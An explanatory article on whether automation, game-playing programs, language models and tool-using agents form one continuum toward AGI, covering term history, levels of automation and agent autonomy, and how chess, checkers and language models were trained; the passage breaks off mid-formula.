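# From early computer automation to general-purpose artificial agents: the proposed continuum, where current systems stand, and which milestones matter for risk

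## The proposed scale and the systems on it

Computers have done mental work for people since the middle of the twentieth century, when the first business machines added up wages by following fixed instructions. Later computers played chess at champion level, translated text and held conversations, and the most capable systems of late 2026 can carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Researchers, companies and governments often describe all these machines as points on one scale. The low end is plain automation, in which a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Near the high end is a hypothetical agent with roughly human breadth and ability, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some people add a further point for superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all mental work.

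People also use the scale to reason about danger. It makes sense to ask how far along the scale current systems are, and at what point to start worrying, if the scale is real, but otherwise those questions need to be reworded.

### Programs, models and harnesses

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In older software, people wrote every rule for the task. In machine learning, programmers write a program with many adjustable numbers, and a second program changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of data or receive good feedback. This process is called training, and the program with its numbers set is called a model. To make a language model, developers train a model on text until it can predict what comes next, usually a word or a piece of one. The model produces whole passages by predicting repeatedly.

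On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. In tool use, other software treats some of that text as a command (such as to search the web or run code), carries it out, and adds the result to the model's next input. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's tools and memory and runs it over repeated turns.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the test-makers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A place on any scale therefore describes a model and its harness together. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori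 and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Five reference systems

Five systems mark out the range that the scale has to cover.

- A payroll program of the 1950s worked out each employee's wages from hours, rates and deductions, by rules that programmers had written in full.
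- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997.
- AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules.
- GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt almost any task that a user could set out as text, with very mixed results.
- A tool-using agent of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra in a harness, takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it over many turns, running code and checking what comes back.

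That order is chronological, and a later system is not necessarily more general. People once thought of chess as uniquely human, as Wright (2026) recalls in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, and Deep Blue's victory ended that belief. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was no more general than the payroll program.

### Three claims in one

The single scale bundles three claims together, and any of them could fail while another survived.

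One view is that the payroll program and the agent of 2026 differ in degree, not in kind. Google DeepMind's framework for grading AI, on which Burnell and colleagues build, roughly fits this view because it treats intelligence as continuous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are more sceptical about AI, lend it indirect support. They call AI a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), but they are comparing AI with other technologies rather than AI systems with one another. On the other side, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes models such as GPT as having turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. That sounds like a change of kind, although a large enough change of degree might look the same from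 outside.

The next claim is that the systems fall into a single order. This requires more than the first claim, because systems can differ by degree in both performance (how well they do a given task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do or learn). One system plainly ranks above another if it is at least as high on both and higher on one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Neither ranks above the other by this test, and the same is true of Deep Blue and GPT-3. Ranking them requires deciding how much generality is worth how much performance, and no measurement of the systems settles that. The DeepMind framework describes intelligence as both continuous, which supports the first claim, and "multidimensional", which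 counts against a single order.

The last claim is that risk changes at certain points in the order. For instance, danger might jump once a system matches the breadth of human abilities, or once it can improve its own design. This could happen even on a smooth scale, just as water warms evenly and then boils. A specific skill, such as breaking into computer networks, could also change the risk whether or not anybody can rank the systems that have it.

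The essay *agi (disambiguation)* accepts something like the first claim and disputes a popular form of the last. It argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, because harms and benefits grow as systems improve, whether or not any company has announced AGI. It compares AGI to climate change, where talk of one global tipping point obscures many regional ones that scientists cannot predict exactly. If that comparison holds, AGI has no single decisive threshold but may have many smaller ones.

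### Where the words came from

The name "artificial intelligence" goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955. It asked for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The planned topics included language, abstraction, networks of artificial neurons, and self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. They held that the main obstacle was the difficulty of writing programs that made full use of the machines, "not lack of machine capacity". They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

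The proposal has no separate word for general intelligence, and none was needed, since the whole project aimed at it. A distinction became necessary later, when the systems that worked turned out to be specialized, and researchers came to call them "narrow". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* still makes this distinction, listing Deep Blue and AlphaZero as superhuman within their domains but short of general intelligence.

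The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. *Nanotechnology and International Security* was about the arms race that this technology might set off. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read like a neutral description of ability, but Gubrud used it as the premise of an argument about risk. He argued that people limit the pace of weapons production because they tire, make mistakes and resist being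 sent to war, and that if machines replaced human brains, the war machine could run itself "without delay or resistance".

A version of the third claim is therefore as old as the term itself. Gubrud was less committed to a scale that passes through a human level. He did not require his systems to be conscious or to resemble people, and he expected actual systems to develop in varied forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

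Hardly anyone adopted Gubrud's phrase. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel says "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*.

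The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a chess player as strong as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis they associated with John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, because no real system is good at everything. He preferred to say that some systems are more general than others, and he distinguished how general they are from how intelligent they are.

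*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used "AGI" to name a field distinguished by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Its definition differs from Gubrud's, and the difference still causes confusion. Goertzel and Pennachin require a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could take over a person's work. A system might meet one definition but not the other, so whether OpenAI was right to suggest in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent depended partly on the definition used.

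### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument about degree and kind is more than a century older than these terms. In the 1830s and 1840s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, a French account of lectures Babbage had given in Turin, with long notes of her own. She explained that the engine would be programmable, and so much more than a calculator. But she also wrote that it could not originate anything; it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

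Her remark was less dismissive than it can sound. She thought the engine might produce results that nobody had ever worked out, including ones too laborious for people to reach in practice, as long as somebody knew the series of operations that led to them. The payroll program meets this condition because the programmer knows every step, even though the clerk doesn't know the total in advance.

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed judging machines by an "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He conceded, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, that the machines Lovelace knew gave her no reason to expect one that learned, but her lack of evidence didn't show that they couldn't learn. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could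 imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn, the engine could have too, given a suitable program.

This strongly supports the view that the hardware differs in degree. The computer that ran a 1950s payroll and the computers that run a 2026 agent are the same kind of machine, differing in size and speed, but that doesn't show that their programs are the same kind.

Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and he blamed the opposite view on the false assumption that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Elsewhere in the paper, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Lovelace could have accepted all of this,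 since whoever wrote the program still knew its steps.

Learning seriously challenges her condition. Turing estimated that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested that it would be faster to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Part of the education could use reward and punishment, with the machine built so that a punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward makes them more likely. He had tried this on one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

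Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can still learn, because learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. Modern training has the same two layers, a fixed procedure and the numbers it adjusts. Turing predicted that the teacher would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour.

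Whether AlphaZero refutes Lovelace depends on what she meant. If she meant that everything a machine does traces back to instructions from people, her claim holds for AlphaZero, because its makers wrote the procedure by which it learned. If she meant that people must know how to do a task, step by step, before a machine can do it, AlphaZero is a counterexample, because its makers could not have written down how to play as it does.

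Turing left the question of degree or kind less settled than his reply suggests. He saw a "clear contrast" between teaching a machine and ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Yet he also supposed that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the discipline of ordinary computation. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, only replies to the arguments against them.

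## Levels of automation and autonomy

Lovelace's condition, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, is a good guide to which work computers took over first. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built an economic theory on much the same idea. They call a task "routine" if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Working out a payroll and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line are routine. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque are not, though most adults find both easy.

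Computers first took over tasks whose rules people could write down. They therefore replaced much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators long before they could drive a taxi. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver, for example, cannot list the steps by which she judges that a pedestrian is about to leave the kerb, so a programmer has no steps to code.

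Autor and colleagues checked the theory against US data on the tasks in each occupation from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine and more non-routine work, and the shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the shift was small and statistically insignificant. The shift also appeared among workers at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main explanation.

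The line between routine and non-routine work can move. A machine need not do everything a person did to take over much of the job. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work, though they could not verify a signature. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings, as on an assembly line, where each windscreen goes into the same place every time. And some programs, such as neural networks, recognize patterns without written rules. In 2003, Autor and colleagues mentioned these programs only in a footnote, as they thought the programs had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

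### Dividing a task between a person and a machine

Many machines do only part of a task and leave the rest to a person. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines underwater vehicles that people steered remotely to find and recover objects. Nobody at the time could build a robot to do such jobs alone, so designers had to decide how the operator and the computer should share the work. The report describes ten options in a three-page table. Later writers usually reprint a condensed version, which is roughly as follows.

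1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
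9. The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything without involving the person.

The list ranks levels by how much say a person has over a decision, but the criterion changes along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in whether it acts when the person doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. The levels don't depend on how good or how difficult the decision is, so a household thermostat, which switches the heating on without asking or telling anyone, belongs near the top.

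Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue did all the analysis and chose its own moves, while a human operator typed in Kasparov's moves and moved the computer's pieces. A single level for the whole system would not show that a person still supplied the information and carried out the actions. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so an operator who no longer chooses the actions may have to learn the rather different job of watching a machine choose them.

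The engineering body SAE International publishes the best-known scale for cars. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) divides up the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. The 2021 revision kept the same six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits |
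|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | No sustained part of the driving | The driver, who is driving already |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steering or speed, but not both | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2: Partial | Steering and speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3: Conditional | All the driving, in limited conditions | A person, when the system requests it |
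| 4: High | All the driving, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5: Full | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Up to level 4, this scale ranks systems by how much of the driving the car does. A level 4 system already drives without human help, and level 5 only adds more places where it can do so. A shuttle that carries passengers around a company campus can be at level 4, so a high level does not imply a broadly capable system.

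SAE International assigns the level to the feature that is running, so the same car can be at level 1 on an open road and level 3 in a traffic jam. The level also describes the roles the designers intended. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and the feature stays at level 1.

### Scales for AI agents

Writers on AI agents more often speak of autonomy, meaning how far people allow a system to decide and act without their approval. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023) treats autonomy separately from performance and generality, which it grades on a grid. It names six levels of autonomy after the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A grammar checker is a tool, and a language model that summarizes documents on request is a consultant. At the expert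 level, the AI leads the work while a person gives feedback or does subtasks. At the agent level, the AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues hold that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without obliging anyone to use them. Even once fully self-driving cars are common, they note, people may want to drive for pleasure or to teach a learner. Besides permission to act alone, they assume that an AI at their top level acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. An unreliable system with every check removed would be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense, but would not meet that description.

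Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, prints the two scales one after the other, which shows how easy they are to confuse. On the DeepMind scale, a "consultant" is an AI that waits until a person calls on it, while on the user-based scale it is a person who advises while the agent leads.

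To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues give an agent the same economics research request at every level, without changing its model, tools or computer. A coding agent can illustrate the same point. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer asks the agent to fix the fault. The agent can read and change the code, run tests and release a new version.

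- Level 1, user as operator: The programmer leads the investigation. She reads the error logs and decides where to look. The agent explains a piece of code when she asks and suggests lines as she types, but nothing goes in unless she accepts it.
- Level 2, user as collaborator: The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She goes through the payment records, which she knows well, while the agent writes a test that reproduces the double charge. She can open the agent's half-finished work and rewrite it at any time.
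- Level 3, user as consultant: The agent does the work and finds that a customer who clicks "pay" twice sends two payment requests. It asks her whether the shop should ignore the second click or show a message. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no means of editing its work directly.
- Level 4, user as approver: The agent chooses a repair by itself and tests it. It contacts her only when it cannot go on alone, for instance because it needs a password, or when it is about to put the new version live. She then says yes or no.
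- Level 5, user as observer: The agent repairs the code and puts it live. She can read the log of what it did and press an emergency stop, but she cannot redirect it.

The finished code might be identical in all five cases, but the level affects her chance of catching a mistake, such as a "repair" that stops any customer from ordering the same thing twice in a day. At levels 1 to 3 she would probably notice the mistake while the work was going on. At level 4 her chance depends on how carefully she reads before approving, and Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve requests without checking them. At level 5 she might first hear of the mistake from a customer.

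All five levels start with a request from a user, so they do not cover who may start a task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes the authority to start a task from the authority to break it into parts, to carry it out, and to change how the people and the AI work together. An agent that watches the shop's logs and opens repair jobs on its own initiative has a freedom that the user-role scale does not measure, even if the programmer approves every repair.

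### Permission and ability

A weak system can have a lot of autonomy, and a strong one can have very little. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs in the background of an application and processes large numbers of sums without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. The payroll program of the 1950s was similar, since no clerk approved each line of arithmetic. A strong system such as GPT-6 Astra has less autonomy than that program if its user makes it wait for approval before every command.

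Both permission and ability affect risk. A weak coding agent that nobody supervises may delete a shop's order records by mistake. A strong agent that a programmer checks at each step may make fewer mistakes, but her checks help little if she cannot follow the code she is approving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' own agents by risk, adopts the user-role levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The level is a sensible factor to include, but it can mislead on its own. For example, Feng and colleagues judge an agent that can earn money entirely by itself to be about as risky as one that needs a user to click "approve" first.

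Autonomy is also hard to measure separately from ability. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first tries a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user steps in, at first only to approve or reject actions and then with more involvement in each round, until the agent succeeds. However, an agent can fail the first round either because it is not good enough or because its designers made it wait for approval. The success rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to read the logs closely to tell them apart.

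Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines how much autonomy users actually allow. Its main data come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so greater ability cannot be the whole cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or set it more ambitious tasks, and the product itself was improving.

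Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, although Anthropic warns that human working time and the agent's running time are not directly comparable. The evidence for an overhang is suggestive at best. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and a user who expects a long task to fail half the time has good reason to keep checking. Data on Anthropic's own staff provide stronger support. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

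Autonomy also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because an agent may not use the permission a user grants. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product.

### The case against levels

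In 2012 the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop defining levels of autonomy. During a mission, a person may control some functions while the machine handles others, so one system can be at several levels at once, and this division changes as the mission goes on. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2013, adding that "autonomy" covers both a machine's capacity to manage by itself and its freedom from outside control.

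No single level describes the coding agent's autonomy, which can vary by task and over time. Its user might let it edit files freely, require it to ask before deploying anything, and bar it from the customer database. During an outage, she might drop the approval step for an hour.

Another difficulty is that a ladder implies that people lose control as machines gain it, and Anthropic's data are evidence against this. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They relied less on approving actions in advance and more on supervising the work as it happened. They therefore gave the agent more autonomy as measured by approvals, but less as measured by interruptions. The user-role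 scale has no obvious place for them, since an observer cannot redirect the agent and an approver gets involved only when the agent asks.

Some of this criticism is misplaced. Sheridan and Verplank meant their list to describe design options, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The model he published that year with Parasuraman and Wickens already gives each function its own level, and SAE International ties its levels to the feature in use at the time. These versions can describe a system whose autonomy varies, but they don't give a single number for the whole system. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have continued to debate the frameworks. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue on the subject, which opened with an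 article by David Kaber on what such frameworks assume.

The best argument for distinguishing levels of automation is that they measurably affect people. Designers used to assign each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, and some researchers proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved and alert. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a test of this idea on a simulated control task, using various levels of automation that sometimes failed. Automation helped people most when it carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. The result favours the four-function model over a single scale, because the effect depended on which part of the job the machine had taken over.

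## Programmed skill and learned skill

A level of automation describes how people and a machine share a task, but not where the machine's skill came from. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both chose their chess moves without human intervention, so they had the same autonomy during a game. But IBM's engineers programmed a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue, while AlphaZero's developers programmed in little beyond the rules. Even systems that learn most of their skill depend on people for something, such as the rules of the task, which features to measure, the goal, the data or a way to check answers.

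### Shannon's chess design

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) set out the design that the strongest chess programs followed for decades. He also explained why perfect play was impractical. In principle, a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best move. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

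Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating which side is better off in each resulting position. His example scoring formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with one of three weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so the program will not give it up for any other gain.

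Because the opponent chooses every other move, Shannon had the program assume that the opponent would always make the reply that lowers its score most. In his example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies bring their values to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. For a deeper search, the program starts from the furthest positions and works back, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves. This procedure is now called minimax. Shannon warned that the scoring formula works only in quiet positions, because a player who has just captured a queen has a high score but may lose their own queen on the next move.

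People supplied all the chess knowledge in this design: the rules, the features, the weight of each feature and the goal. Shannon called the weights for weak pawns and available moves "merely the writer's rough estimate".

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue used Shannon's basic design on very fast hardware. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he had originally wanted to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second on average.

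Besides making Deep Blue fast, the team aimed to build every scoring term from chess books into its chips, and added terms to deal with the known weaknesses of computer players. Deep Blue therefore won by applying largely human ideas about what makes a position good to far more positions than any person could consider.

### Samuel's checkers program

Decades before that match, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that adjusted its own scoring formula. The program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), used Shannon's look-ahead and his assumption about the opponent's replies. It selected 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and set their weights. The formula's one other term, the advantage in pieces, stayed fixed.

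To adjust the weights, the program needed a better estimate of each position to aim at, without a person to supply one. Samuel used the score from the look-ahead, because a score based on several further moves is usually more reliable than one calculated directly from the board. The program compared the score it had saved for a position with the score its look-ahead gave on the next turn. If the later score was higher, the formula had scored the position too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight.

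A simplified example shows the arithmetic of this kind of update. Suppose the formula has two features, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The first feature is 2 because the program has two more available moves than its opponent, and the second is −1 because it has one fewer piece in the centre.

- The current value is 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5.
- The look-ahead gives a target of 2.1, so the value is 0.6 too low.
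- Each weight changes by a step size of 0.1, times the error, times the feature.
- The first weight becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.12.
- The second weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × (−1) = 0.44.
- The new value is 1.12 × 2 + 0.44 × (−1) = 1.80.

The update halves the error, from 0.6 to 0.3. A larger step would reduce the error more, but one unusual position could then undo what the program had learned from many others. Samuel's program actually used a less direct rule. It recorded how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of the error, and set the weights in proportion to powers of two.

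A formula trained to agree with its own later scores can succeed without measuring good play. Samuel pointed out that the program might settle on a quantity unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes, so the earlier and later scores would always match. The fixed term for pieces prevented this and also set the direction of learning. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

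The program practised against itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula, in case it had got stuck. Learning was erratic in the first 28 games, but by the end observers described the program as a better-than-average player. It still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

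Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, which cast doubt on Lovelace's condition long before AlphaZero. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported a much-improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), replaced the list of features and the scoring formula with a neural network, a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The connection strengths start at random values, so at first the network plays at random.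 Training then repeats four steps.

1. The program searches from the current position by simulating 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely and good, and moves that it has not tried much yet.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move and uses the counts to choose one. These counts usually reflect better judgement than the network's first guess.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
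4. It adjusts the network so that its estimate moves towards the actual result and its move probabilities move towards the search's choices.

The improved network then guides the next search. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the network's estimate, **π** is the set of move probabilities from the search, and **p** is the set from the network. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, from growing too large.

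The first term resembles Samuel's update, except that its target is the actual result of the game instead of the program's own later score. AlphaZero therefore did not need a fixed term for pieces to keep its scores tied to winning. It came to value pieces less than people usually do. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) notes that the program would give up pieces early in a game for gains much later. Samuel's program could not have learned this, because he had fixed the value of pieces himself.

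The learned network also made the search much more selective. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine with hand-built features. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recounts that critics called the match unfair because of the hardware and settings, and that the final version of the study corrected the match conditions. In that version, AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, and it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. According to chess24, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind only with a thirtieth.

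These figures don't mean that AlphaZero needed less computing overall. Evaluating a position with a large network takes much more computing than applying a scoring formula, and most of AlphaZero's computing was done before the match. For chess, it played 44 million training games in about nine hours, using 5,000 specialized processors to generate them.

People still supplied the rules, which the program used to simulate moves and determine who had won. They also arranged the network's input as a grid like the board, set a maximum length for chess and shogi games, and used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much randomness to add. But they gave the program no human games, openings or piece values.

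### GPT-3 and next-word training

Ordinary text has no winner, so a language model needs another kind of training target. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of a passage. It gave a probability to every possible next word, and training raised the probability of the word that actually came next. If the passage began "The capital of France is", "Paris" would become slightly more probable. Each word serves as the answer for the words before it, so nobody has to label the text.

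GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Predicting the next word in this text takes many skills because the text covers a huge range of subjects. Continuing a French recipe well requires some knowledge of French and cooking, and continuing a page of sums requires some arithmetic.

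Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). A prompt for translation might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one without a translation. GPT-3 continued the pattern by translating the last sentence, without any change to its adjustable numbers.

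On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The 71.2% was the best score at the time for a model that could not look anything up, including models trained specially for the test. GPT-3 did worse on some tests of reading and of whether one statement follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2, a model over a hundred times smaller, mostly could not pick up tasks from so few examples.

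Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognizes one it saw in training. Recognition could easily explain translation, since the web is full of translated text. It explains less well how GPT-3 could sometimes use a made-up word correctly after a single definition. In either case, the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, because they don't change the model itself.

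GPT-3's developers did not give it rules of grammar or a list of useful features. They trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, which contained nearly everything the model could draw on, and users specified the task. A person who asks a question wants a correct answer, but the model was trained to produce a likely continuation, which can be false because people often write things that are false.

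### Learning from answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can give a language model a target as clear as winning a game. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, can then train the model on its own attempts. This method has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, up to the systems of late 2026.

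Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used. They started with a model that had already learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a simple program rewarded those with the right final answer. It gave a separate reward for setting out the answer in the required format. The training program then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

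$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

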